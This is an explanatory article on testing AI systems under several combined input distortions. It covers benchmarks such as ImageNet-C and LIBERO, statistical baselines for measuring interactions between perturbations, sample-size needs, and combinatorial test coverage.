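# Compound Input Perturbations: Testing AI Systems Under Several Challenging Conditions at Once

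## What is a compound input perturbation, and why do distortions occur together?

A compound input perturbation is two or more distortions, or changed conditions, acting on the same input to an AI system. Researchers study them in image classifiers, speech recognisers, robots and language models. Systems in use often encounter several distortions at once, but most robustness tests (tests of how well a system performs when its input gets worse) change one condition at a time.

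A single frame from a car's front camera on a rainy night can be distorted in several ways at once. The scene is dark, with glare around the headlamps. Falling rain leaves pale streaks. Drops on the lens bend the view behind them, and if the camera focuses on the drops, the road blurs. The dim light adds grain, the car's motion smears whatever is close, and the frame is compressed when it is stored. Image restoration researchers already treat several of these as separate problems. *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation* (2025) presents 11,200 pairs of rainy and clean night images, with one subset for rain streaks, one for raindrops and one for both together. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) sorts its photographs by day and night and by whether the camera focused on the drops or on the background. Drops on the lens can also be common in driving data. *Adver-City*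 (2024), which compares several driving datasets, reports rain splatter on the lens in most of its samples from one of them, Boreas.

### Terms

A *perturbation* is a change to an input, or to the conditions around it, that leaves the correct answer or the task unchanged. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian in dry weather should also find her in rain. A *factor* is one condition a tester can vary, such as lighting, blur or the wording of a question. A *severity level* is a numbered step in a perturbation's strength. A *single-factor test* applies one perturbation under otherwise normal conditions. A *compound perturbation* applies two or more perturbations to the same input or, for a robot, during the same attempt at a task. The *order* of a combination is the number of perturbations active at once, so rain plus darkness has order two.

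Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, a method for searching through combinations, write this down compactly. They take $n$ perturbation types $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and give each a level $\theta_i$ from 0 to $\ell-1$, where 0 means absent. A configuration $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ sets one level per type, and the test input is

$$x' = T_n\big(\dots T_2(T_1(x,\theta_1),\theta_2)\dots,\theta_n\big).$$

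$T_1$ acts on the original input $x$, $T_2$ acts on the result, and so on. Four perturbation types with six levels each, including zero, give $6^4 = 1{,}296$ configurations. One is the clean input and 20 have a single active perturbation. The other 1,275 are compound, and a single-factor test does not cover them.

The formula also fixes the order of the perturbations, which can affect the result. Blurring a noisy picture smooths away much of the noise, while adding noise after blurring leaves the noise intact. In a real camera, the lens blurs the image first, then the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. A test script that uses a different order produces images that a real camera would not produce.

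Testers partly decide what counts as one factor. In the driving benchmark nuScenes-C, "Dark" is one of eight corruptions. According to *See through the Dark* (2025), it lowers brightness and contrast and adds random noise. A tester who listed brightness, contrast and noise as separate factors would call "Dark" a combination of order three.

### ImageNet-C and one-at-a-time testing

The model for single-factor testing is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They wrote algorithms for 15 corruptions in four groups:

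- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the image set, every one with a single corruption at a single strength. The tester runs a classifier that has not trained on these corruptions over all 75 and records its error rates. If $e_f(c)$ is the average error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ over the five severities, its corruption error is

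$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c)}{e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c)}.$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, puts easy corruptions, such as a change in brightness, on a similar scale to harder ones, such as fog, which hides the object more. The overall score is the mean of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a common network of the time, misclassified 23.9% of clean images and scored 76.7, so on average across the corruptions it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

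That average does not measure performance on combined corruptions, so two classifiers with the same score could differ widely on an image that is both foggy and blurred. Hendrycks and Dietterich did have combinations in mind, since their introduction says that "novel combinations" of snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people. They also saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image meant to have only Gaussian noise is slightly compressed as well.

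The networks in that first comparison are long obsolete, but later benchmarks kept the design. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) used the geometry of the scene to make the distortions more realistic, so that fog thickens with distance and motion blur is weaker for faraway objects. They still applied one corruption at a time, most of them at five intensities. Arif and colleagues, writing in 2026, still call testing in isolation typical. Outside vision, they describe the same practice in CheckList, a set of behavioural tests for language models, and in ReCode, which tests models that write code.

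There are sensible reasons to test one factor at a time. When a score falls, the tester knows what caused the fall, and 75 runs are manageable. But single-factor tests don't show how a system handles combinations, which matters because distortions don't usually occur alone.

### Why distortions arrive together

Sometimes one cause, such as darkness, produces several distortions. A pixel on a camera sensor counts photons, and the count fluctuates by roughly its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day fluctuates by about 100, or 1%. At night it may collect only 100 and fluctuate by about 10, or 10%. The camera can raise its gain to brighten the image, but this amplifies the noise too. It can also keep the shutter open for longer, but this blurs anything that moves. An object crossing the image at 200 pixels a second smears over 2 pixels in a 1/100-second exposure and over 8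 pixels in a 1/25-second exposure. Cameras usually do some of both, so dark frames tend to be both noisy and blurred. Kar and colleagues simulate noise with a low-light corruption that also darkens the image, and blur with a corruption that mimics camera movement during exposure, but their benchmark never applies both corruptions to the same image.

Distortions occur together in medical video too. In the patient recordings for *The feasibility of endoscopy-CT image registration in the head and neck*, saliva and other fluids caused bright reflections, and they blurred the picture when they touched the camera. The lighting also changed abruptly as the camera moved close to the airway walls and the sensor adjusted its gain.

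Distortions also accumulate because an input passes through several steps before a model receives it. A camera captures a frame, software resizes and compresses it, and a network transmits it. Each step can damage the output of the one before. *Parameter-Free Matrix Decomposition for Specular Reflections Removal in Endoscopic Images* traces the faults of endoscopy images to acquisition, transmission and compression. Damage from one step can also make the next step more harmful. Noise is fine detail, which takes many bits to encode, so at a fixed bit rate a noisy frame loses more of its real content than a clean one. Speech passes through similar steps. A voice from across a kitchen picks up echo and the hum of a fan, and then a phone compresses all of it.

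Even unrelated distortions will coincide by chance. Suppose ten independent distortions each affect 10% of inputs. The probability that an input has none is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and the probability that it has exactly one is $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9}$, or about 39%. The remaining 26% of inputs have two or more, including about 7% with three or more. About 40% of distorted inputs therefore have a compound perturbation.

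Common causes can lower the share of inputs with two or more distortions below 26% while making the distorted inputs much worse. If all ten conditions always appear together, only 10% of inputs have two or more distortions, and the other 90% are clean. Any particular pair then appears in 10% of inputs instead of 1%, and every distorted input has all ten distortions.

### How often it happens

Direct measurements of how often distortions occur together are scarce, and most come from datasets selected for other purposes. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) tabulates the images of BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard-camera scenes, by weather and time of day. Of 69,863 labelled training images, 2,208 (3.2%) show a rainy night. Night images make up 40.0% of the set and rainy ones 7.3%, so rainy nights would make up 2.9% if rain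 and night were independent, as one would roughly expect them to be. For snowy nights, the observed and expected shares are both 3.2%.

The 3.2% reflects the mix of footage in the dataset rather than a driver's actual exposure, since *BDD100K* (2018) describes roughly equal numbers of day and night videos, with large portions of extreme weather. The 3.2% is also a poor count of compound frames, because each image has only one weather label, so rain with fog cannot appear in the table, and the labels do not cover blur, grain or drops on the lens. Other datasets give less information about how conditions overlap. *DriveDiTFit* (2024) lists the nuScenes driving data as 21.9% rainy and 11.6% night, but from those figures alone, the share of rainy nights could be anywhere from zero to 11.6%.

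Photographs by blind people give a better view of distortions proper. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had five crowdworkers label each of 39,181 images from VizWiz, a phone app through which blind users ask about what is in front of them. Bad framing affected 55.6% of the images, blur 41.0% and wrong rotation 17.5%. To see whether flaws go together, Chiu and colleagues defined an index for a pair of flaws $A$ and $B$:

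$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B)}.$$

The score is zero when two flaws are independent and positive when $A$ makes $B$ more likely. Almost every pair had a positive score. Even "too bright" and "too dark" scored 0.73, and inspection confirmed that some images had both flaws. Given that 5.3% of images were too bright and 5.6% were too dark, this score means that about 9.5% of the too-bright images were also too dark, compared with 5.6% if the flaws were independent.

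Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, counted combinations of flaws in a subset of VizWiz photographs that shows packaged products. Of 1,130 flawed images, 670 (59.3%) had more than one flaw. The most common pair was blur with bad framing, on 242 images, and 132 images had blur, bad framing and rotation together. Images counted as flawed only if at least four of five crowdworkers had flagged a quality problem, which leaves out mild cases, and if most of them could still recognise the content, which leaves out the worst. These exclusions push the share in opposite directions, so 59.3% should not be read as a rate for blind users' photographs in general. The positive links that Chiu and colleagues found across the full collection are firmer evidence that flaws occur together. A shared cause probably explains many of these links, since someone who cannot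 check a picture cannot correct its focus, framing or angle.

*An objective comparison of detection and segmentation algorithms for artefacts* (Ali, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) states that many kinds of artefact can corrupt more than 60% of an endoscopy frame and nearly 70% of a video sequence. These figures do not show how often any two kinds occur together, but the paper also reports that different kinds frequently overlap, so its annotators could give one spot in an image several labels.

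A rare combination of distortions can account for a large share of failures, including road accidents, so its frequency is only part of what matters.

### Stacked distortions and mixed test sets

In a compound perturbation, two or more distortions act on the same input. A test set in which one video is foggy, another overexposed and another shaky contains several kinds of distortion but no compound perturbations, because each video has only one problem. Papers do not always make this distinction clear.

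*RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) corrupted the picture, the sound or both in a set of test videos for detecting violent events. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector ranks violent moments above normal ones. The baseline detector scored 78.36 on clean videos and 71.45 under "mixed corruptions" of the picture, with every video affected. When the eight picture corruptions were tested one at a time, the average score was 65.61. The mixed test spreads the corruption types across the videos, so its score reflects a blend of easy and hard cases. A reader who took "mixed" to mean "stacked" would wrongly conclude that eight corruptions together do less harm than a typical one alone.

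The same experiments also include pairs of corruptions applied at the same time, one to the picture and one to the sound. Motion blur alone lowered the baseline's score to 69.46 and background babble alone lowered it to 68.21, while together they lowered it to 54.66. Bit errors in the picture and channel noise in the sound each lowered it to about 65.6, and together they lowered it to 45.50. These drops are clearly larger than any in the mixed rows, but whether they exceed what the separate effects would predict depends on the reference point used for comparison.

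Natural datasets need the same check. ACDC, a driving dataset for adverse conditions, has 1,000 foggy, 1,000 rainy, 1,000 snowy and 1,006 night images, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), but no category for rainy nights. BDD100K records weather and time of day separately, so testers can select rainy-night images. Becker and colleagues count 1,764 clear-day, 396 rainy-day, 3,274 clear-night and 286 rainy-night images among its 10,000 labelled validation images. That is enough to compare rain alone, night alone and both together, although the streets differ between conditions.

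## When does a combination do more harm than its parts predict?

An *interaction* is a difference between the result under a combination of perturbations and the result that a stated baseline predicts from each perturbation alone. Two perturbations often do more damage together than either does alone, but that isn't enough to show an interaction. "Worse than expected" has no definite meaning until the tester names the baseline, and common baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

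For two factors A and B, let $s_{00}$ be the success rate on clean inputs, $s_{10}$ the rate with A alone, $s_{01}$ the rate with B alone and $s_{11}$ the rate with both.

### Four baselines

*Additive loss* is the assumption that each factor lowers the score by the same number of percentage points whether or not the other is present. The predicted score with both factors is $s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00}$.

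*Independence* assumes that each factor spares a fixed share of the inputs the system would otherwise get right. Factor A spares $s_{10}/s_{00}$ of them and B spares $s_{01}/s_{00}$, so the prediction is

$$s_{00}\cdot\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\cdot\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

Pharmacologists call this Bliss independence. *Review of Predicting Synergistic Drug Combinations* writes it in terms of harm, as $E = E_1 + E_2 - E_1E_2$, or equivalently $1-E = (1-E_1)(1-E_2)$.

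Under the *weakest single factor* baseline, only the more damaging factor matters. The prediction is $\min(s_{10}, s_{01})$, and the *weakest-single gap* is $s_{11}$ minus that minimum.

*Additivity in log-odds* converts each success rate $s$ to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ and adds the two factors' shifts on that scale. Logistic regression without an interaction term relies on this assumption. The assumption suits a system with a safety margin, where the first perturbation uses up the margin but causes few visible failures, and the second then causes many.

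Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time on clean inputs, 80% under A alone, 70% under B alone and 50% under both together. The odds of success are 19 on clean inputs, 4 under A and 2.33 under B. The log-odds prediction for both together is therefore odds of $4 \times 2.33 / 19 \approx 0.49$, or a success rate of about 33%.

| Baseline | Predicted success with both | Observed 50% is |
|---|---|---|
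| Additive loss | 55% | 5 points worse |
| Independence | about 59% | 9 points worse |
| Weakest single factor | 70% | 20 points worse |
| Log-odds | about 33% | 17 points better |

The same four numbers show a harmful interaction on three scales and a mild one, with less harm than predicted, on the fourth.

When both factors do harm, the weakest-single prediction is always the highest, followed by the independence prediction and then the additive one. The independence prediction exceeds the additive one by exactly $(s_{00}-s_{10})(s_{00}-s_{01})/s_{00}$, which is positive because each factor causes some loss, so no result can match both. Similarly, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two exposures in epidemiology both have an effect, there must be an interaction on some scale, so saying only that one exists is not very informative.

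A result worse than all four predictions is more convincing. The violence detector that AlMarri and colleagues tested scored 54.66 with motion blur and background babble together. From its clean and single-corruption scores, the four baselines predict about 59.3, 60.5, 68.2 and 57.4 (in table order), all higher than the actual score. These scores are average precision rather than success rates, so the independence and log-odds figures are rough analogies.

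### Choosing between them

In lung cancer data, the sign of the interaction between smoking and asbestos depends on the scale. In the figures that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the separate increases to the baseline predicts a risk of 1.51%, about a third of the actual risk. But smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so multiplying the two effects predicts about 53 times the baseline risk, more than the actual 41 times.

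VanderWeele and Knol recommend using both scales, and argue for always including the additive one because it measures differences in the number of cases. Removing asbestos lowers a smoker's risk by 3.55 percentage points and a non-smoker's by only 0.56, so it should be removed from smokers' homes first, even though asbestos multiplies risk more for non-smokers. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) describes a consensus among epidemiologists for using additivity to assess whether two causes act together biologically. The argument about counting cases also applies to AI systems, since an operator who wants to know how many extra failures rainy nights will cause needs the additive comparison.

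The multiplicative scale carries over less directly, because epidemiologists multiply risks of the bad outcome, while robustness researchers usually multiply success rates. In the worked example, A multiplies the failure rate by 4 and B by 6, so a starting failure rate of 5% leads to an impossible prediction of 120%. Log-odds avoid this problem, and the choice of outcome doesn't matter, because swapping success and failure only changes the sign.

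Geneticists choose a baseline partly by checking which one fits most pairs of genes, reasoning that two randomly chosen genes seldom interact. In *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025) tested three baselines on the growth rates of yeast with two mutations. Where the healthier of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the double mutants typically grew 0.8 points slower than the product of the single rates, 16.8 points slower than the weaker single mutant and 9.8 points faster than the additive prediction. Robustness researchers could do the same with a large set of perturbation pairs. But if most pairs of perturbations do compound, a baseline fitted to the typical pair would make that compounding look normal.

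There are also practical reasons to prefer one scale over another. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues that an effect is more likely to carry over to a new population on the scale where it varies least between groups. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) warns that a scale chosen to remove an interaction may be hard to interpret. Drug researchers have long disputed which baseline to use. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) recounts that a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, settled for having researchers write "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" according to the model they had used. Loewe's model treats one drug as an extra dose of the other, which resembles stacking two kinds of blur.

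*Interpretation of interaction* distinguishes quantitative interactions, which a change of scale can remove, from qualitative ones, where a factor's effect changes direction. For example, brightening an image may reduce recognition accuracy by day and increase it at night, and no rescaling of accuracy would remove that reversal.

Because of this distinction, the weakest-single gap shows an interaction only when it is positive. A positive gap means that adding the milder factor to the harsher one raised the success rate, although the milder factor does harm by itself, which is a qualitative interaction. The other three baselines predict a negative gap even when there is no interaction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports this gap and notes that a negative value does not by itself show anything beyond failures accumulating independently. *Decomposing the Generalization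 Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides the gap by the lower single-factor success rate, which gives −29% in the worked example. Its finding that most pairs of factors do not compound means that most pairs were about as hard as their harder factor, which is a stronger finding than agreement with independence would have been.

### LIBERO-Plus and the covariance of perturbations

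LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, and several robustness benchmarks build on it. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measure interaction with a "compositionality gap", which looks unlike any of the four baselines. Imagine the same number of runs under each of the four conditions: clean, A, B, and both. Keep only the successful runs, and give each one two indicators, $D_A$ and $D_B$, equal to 1 if that perturbation was present and 0 if not. The gap is the covariance of the two indicators among the successes:

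$$\Delta = P(D_A{=}1, D_B{=}1 \mid \text{success}) - P(D_A{=}1 \mid \text{success})\,P(D_B{=}1 \mid \text{success}).$$

Write $T = s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}$. Among the successes, a share $s_{11}/T$ had both perturbations, $(s_{10}+s_{11})/T$ had A and $(s_{01}+s_{11})/T$ had B. Therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}\,T - (s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{T^2} = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{T^2},$$

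because every other term in the numerator cancels. The denominator is positive, so $\Delta$ is negative exactly when $s_{11} < s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$. The compositionality gap is a test of the independence baseline, including the division by clean success. The negative gaps that Fei and colleagues found therefore show more harm than independence predicts, and leave open whether the same pairs would look harmful on the additive or log-odds scale.

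The size of $\Delta$ is harder to interpret than its sign. In the worked example, the shortfall from independence is 9 percentage points, but $\Delta$ is $-0.085/2.95^2$, or about −0.01. The divisor, $T^2$, also varies from pair to pair. If A and B each lowered success to 30% and the shortfall were still 9 points, $\Delta$ would be about −0.035. A heatmap of $\Delta$ can therefore make one pair look several times worse than another when both fall short of the prediction by the same number of points.

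Fei and colleagues test for significance by applying a chi-square test to a table of the four success counts. The test is too conservative because the table leaves out the failures. With 2,000 runs and a 95% success rate, the number of successes typically varies by about 10, but a test based only on the 1,900 successes allows for variation of about 44, the square root of the count. For the worked example with 2,000 independent runs per condition, the chi-square statistic is about 9.5, while a test of the same hypothesis that includes the failures gives about 31. The omission is no reason to doubt a significant result, but a pair without one may still interact.

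### Following the same case through every test

All the measures so far use averages, which don't show which cases fail. If two perturbations each cause 25% of cases to fail, they could affect the same quarter or two different ones. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) addresses this with *matched evaluation*. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, uses a fixed set of 400 cases, each a task with a particular starting state. A policy (the model that controls the robot) attempts each case seven times, once under each of six perturbations and once under all six together, at the same values as in the single runs. The perturbations change the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of movement, and the wording of the instruction.

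They then compute three success rates:

- $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the six single-factor success rates.
- $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of cases that succeed in all six single runs.
- $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the share that succeed when all six perturbations act at once.

The difference between the last and the first splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}})}_{D} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}})}_{I}.$$

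$D$ depends only on the single runs. It is positive when different perturbations tend to cause failures on the same cases and negative when they tend to cause failures on different ones. $I$ is the change that appears when the perturbations are applied together.

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate this with six imaginary cases. Three of the perturbations cause one failure each, on three different cases, and the other three cause none. The single-factor success rates are 5/6 for the first three perturbations and 1 for the rest, so $S_{\text{indep}} = (5/6)^3 \approx 0.579$. Three of the six cases succeed under every perturbation applied alone, so $S_{\text{conj}} = 0.500$. Two cases succeed in the combined run, so $S_{\text{sim}} \approx 0.333$. $D$ is therefore about −0.08 and $I$ about −0.17. If all three failures had fallen on the same case, $S_{\text{conj}}$ would have been 0.833 and $D$ about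 +0.25, with no change in any single-factor success rate.

Unlike the independence baseline defined earlier, $S_{\text{indep}}$ doesn't divide by clean success. If a policy succeeds on 95% of clean cases and none of the six perturbations affects it, $S_{\text{indep}}$ is $0.95^6$, or 73.5%, because the product counts the ordinary failures six times. The corrected prediction for $k$ factors is $\prod_a S_a / s_{00}^{\,k-1}$, which gives 95% here.

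$I$ can also hide changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. An *emergent failure* is a case that succeeds under each perturbation alone but fails under the combination. A *compensated success* is a case that fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under the combination. If $R_e$ and $R_c$ are the shares of emergent failures and compensated successes among all cases, then $I = R_c - R_e$, while the share of cases whose combined outcome differs from the prediction is $R_e + R_c$.

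In the six-case illustration, three cases survive the single runs and two survive the combined run. These totals could come from one emergent failure, two emergent failures and one compensated success, or three emergent failures and two compensated successes. The single and combined runs disagree on one, three or five cases respectively, but $I$ is −0.17 each time because compensated successes cancel out emergent failures. This cancellation is Sawada and Kasahara's main finding. In one condition where $I$ was indistinguishable from zero, 29.0% of cases had changed outcome.

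### How much disagreement chance produces

A robot policy that succeeds 95% of the time on a test case will occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. If a matched evaluation runs each condition only once, evaluators can't distinguish such a failure from an effect of the combination.

Take the extreme case in which no perturbation has any effect and every run succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of all the others. A case survives all six single runs with probability $0.95^6 \approx 0.735$. The two rates are then

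$$R_e = 0.735 \times 0.05 \approx 4\%, \qquad R_c = 0.265 \times 0.95 \approx 25\%.$$

The single and combined runs disagree in about 29% of cases even though the perturbations don't interact. Most of these cases are compensated successes, meaning they fail at least one single run but pass the combined run. Compensated successes are the majority because a case has six chances to fail in the single runs and only one in the combined run. With two single runs instead of six, their rate would be about 9%.

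This scenario produces an $I$ of +21 points, so it can't explain results in which the two rates cancel, but a small change to it can. Suppose that clean runs always succeed, each perturbation alone makes a run fail with probability 0.05, and the combined run succeeds with probability 0.735, as independence predicts. $R_e$ and $R_c$ are then both about 19.5%, so they cancel, and 39% of cases disagree even though there is no interaction on the independence scale. Real cases are less random, since some starting states are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and this lowers the disagreement due to chance. Even so, a large disagreement with $I$ near zero is weak evidence that perturbations alter each other's effects.

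To check for randomness, Sawada and Kasahara reran the whole evaluation with a new random seed for the three policies whose outputs involve chance. The emergent and compensated rates moved by at most 2.25 and 2.75 points. But pure chance would also produce similar rates in both runs, since two independent evaluations with 400 cases and a true rate of 25% typically differ by about 3 points. Sawada and Kasahara also report that, in almost all conditions, the rates hardly change when they keep only cases that succeed without perturbation, but that would be true in both scenarios above as well.

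A better check is to repeat the evaluation and see whether the same cases fail. If a combination reliably causes certain cases to fail, most of the emergent failures in the first evaluation should recur in the second. Under the 0.95 scenario, only about 4% of them would. For policies without random outputs, a rerun may repeat the first result, so the tester would need to make an irrelevant change, such as moving an object by a millimetre.

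Repeating every condition would give an estimated probability of success for each case instead of a single success or failure. Ten successes out of ten under every single perturbation and two out of ten under the combination would be hard to attribute to luck. The tester could also calculate an independence prediction for each case, compare it with the combined result, and average the differences, which would separate hard cases from bad luck. Ten repeats would increase the number of runs per severity level from 2,800 to 28,000. Repeating only the cases that first appear as emergent failures would take far fewer, with about 15 cases and 1,050 new runs in the 0.95 scenario. The tester must judge these cases on the new runs alone, because the original runs were used to select them. Confirming an emergent failure would still not show which perturbations caused it, because the combined run has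 order six and any subset of the perturbations could be responsible.

### Floors and ceilings

A success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and both limits distort measured interactions. Suppose clean success is 95% and the two factors separately lower it to 40% and 30%. The additive prediction is then −25%, so a system that failed every time under the combination would still do 25 points better than predicted. The independence prediction is about 13%, so a harmful interaction could lower success by at most about 13 points below it.

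The paired measures have the same problem. Sawada and Kasahara point out that few emergent failures are possible when $S_{\text{conj}}$ is close to zero, and few compensated successes when $S_{\text{sim}}$ is close to zero. If a policy already fails almost every case under reworded instructions, testing it can't reveal much about the effect of adding a camera shift.

A bounded scale also distorts ratings well away from its limits. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), which concerns people's ratings on such a scale, shows how the scale can create an interaction. If an underlying quantity $J$ is a plain sum of effects and the rating is $100\,\sigma(J)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, then the interaction in the ratings is proportional to the curvature $\sigma''(J)$ times the product of the two effects. The curvature is positive below the midpoint of the scale and negative above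 it, so two effects in the same direction produce a positive interaction in the lower half and a negative one in the upper half.

Suppose two perturbations each lower a model's log-odds of success by 1.5, with no interaction on that scale. A strong model falls from 95% to about 81% under either one and to 49% under both. Adding the two drops predicts 67%, so the pair looks 18 points more harmful than predicted. A weak model falls from 30% to about 9% under either one and to 2% under both. Adding the drops predicts −13%, so the pair looks 15 points less harmful than predicted. Someone comparing the models in percentage points might conclude that the stronger one is especially vulnerable to combinations, even though each perturbation lowers both models' log-odds by the same amount.

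Easy tests can also hide interactions. If the clean success rate and both single-factor rates are close to 100%, testers can learn almost nothing from the single-factor tests about how much margin each perturbation used up, and the log-odds prediction is based on only a few failures. Testers can avoid much of this problem by choosing severity levels that put the single-factor rates and the predicted rate for the combination in the middle of the scale.

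### Why interactions need more runs

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes sampling error from four success rates. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, starts from a balanced experiment, where the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error (the typical size of its random error) of the estimate of a factor's average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as that effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the effect's. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making the two ratios equal takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many observations. The multiple is 4 if the interaction is as large as the effect and 1 if it is twice as large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also ties the required sample size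 to the shape of the interaction, and notes that interactions are often modest in size.

In the worked example, with 100 separate runs per condition, the additive interaction of −5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a tester needs about 2,100 runs in each of the four conditions, whereas detecting the 15-point effect of factor A alone takes about 70 runs in each of two conditions. The number of runs also depends on the baseline. Detecting the 9-point shortfall from independence takes about 500 runs per condition, and detecting the 20-point weakest-single gap takes about 90. Running the same cases in every condition usually reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty between cases then partly cancel.

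Large samples are hard to collect on real robots. Xie and colleagues ran 12 trials in their physical evaluations, two for each of six tasks. At that sample size, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way. Even if three such sets are pooled for each condition, the difference between two conditions is still uncertain by about 23 points, so a combination could be 10 points worse than the harder of its two perturbations alone without being detected.

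Small samples also tend to make the weakest-single baseline too low, because it is the lower of two noisy estimates. If a system's true success rate is 70% under each of two factors and a tester runs 12 trials of each, the lower measured rate will average about 63%. A combination with a true success rate of 63% would then appear to do no extra harm.

A study that tests many pairs and highlights the worst is likely to overestimate the interaction. Gelman calculates that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such an interaction reaches statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

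## How many factors must a test suite combine?

A factory control system with 20 controls and 10 settings for each has $10^{20}$ possible combinations, far too many to test. But Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability*, note that fewer than 200 tests can include every pair of settings. The 20 controls form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of settings, for a total of 19,000. Every test sets all 20 controls, so it covers 190 of these combinations. If no combination were repeated, 100 tests would be enough. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give 180 as the practical number.

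A test suite has *t-way coverage* if, for any $t$ factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. A *covering array* is a small table of tests that achieves this, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. The 180 tests have two-way, or pairwise, coverage. Any three controls have 1,000 combinations of settings, and 180 tests can include at most 180 of them, or 18%. Whether the missing combinations matter depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure.

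### Evidence from software failures

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this question in 1996. For each recorded failure, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once. In a typical two-condition failure, a recalled medical ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn sketches how such a fault could look in code. The program checks whether the altitude is 0 and, if so, whether the flow is below 2.2. The faulty code runs when both conditions are true, so any test that meets both will run it, whatever the other settings are.

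*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collects the early results. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these flaws, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Some reports were unclear about which conditions were necessary, so the highest counts may be too high. The largest set of error reports, with 329, came from the development of a distributed database at NASA. A single value triggered 67% of those failures, at most two values triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

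Most failures need only one or two factors, and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in 2025, nobody has found a failure that needed more than six. NIST therefore recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, although its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

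Pairwise testing alone has a much more uneven record. Remote Agent was a NASA expert system that planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Kuhn and colleagues recount that pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether its planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The testers did not determine how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs. Kuhn and colleagues also report a study in which researchers deliberately inserted faults into a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Pairwise tests found 53% of the faulty versions, and five-way tests found all of them.

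The limit of six also comes from reported failures. A failure that needs eight conditions will rarely occur, and whoever sees it may be unable to reproduce it. Kuhn suggests that heavy use may remove the simple faults first and leave the complex ones. The browser and server, with tens of millions of users, had more complex failures than the database, which had tens of testers.

### Rain, night and a dirty lens

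A test of a driving system can be written as three digits showing whether rain, night and a dirty lens, in that order, are present (1) or absent (0). Testing one condition at a time uses four tests, 000, 100, 010 and 001, and never combines two conditions. A different set of four, 000, 011, 101 and 110, covers every combination of present and absent for each pair of conditions, but it still misses 111, a dirty lens on a rainy night.

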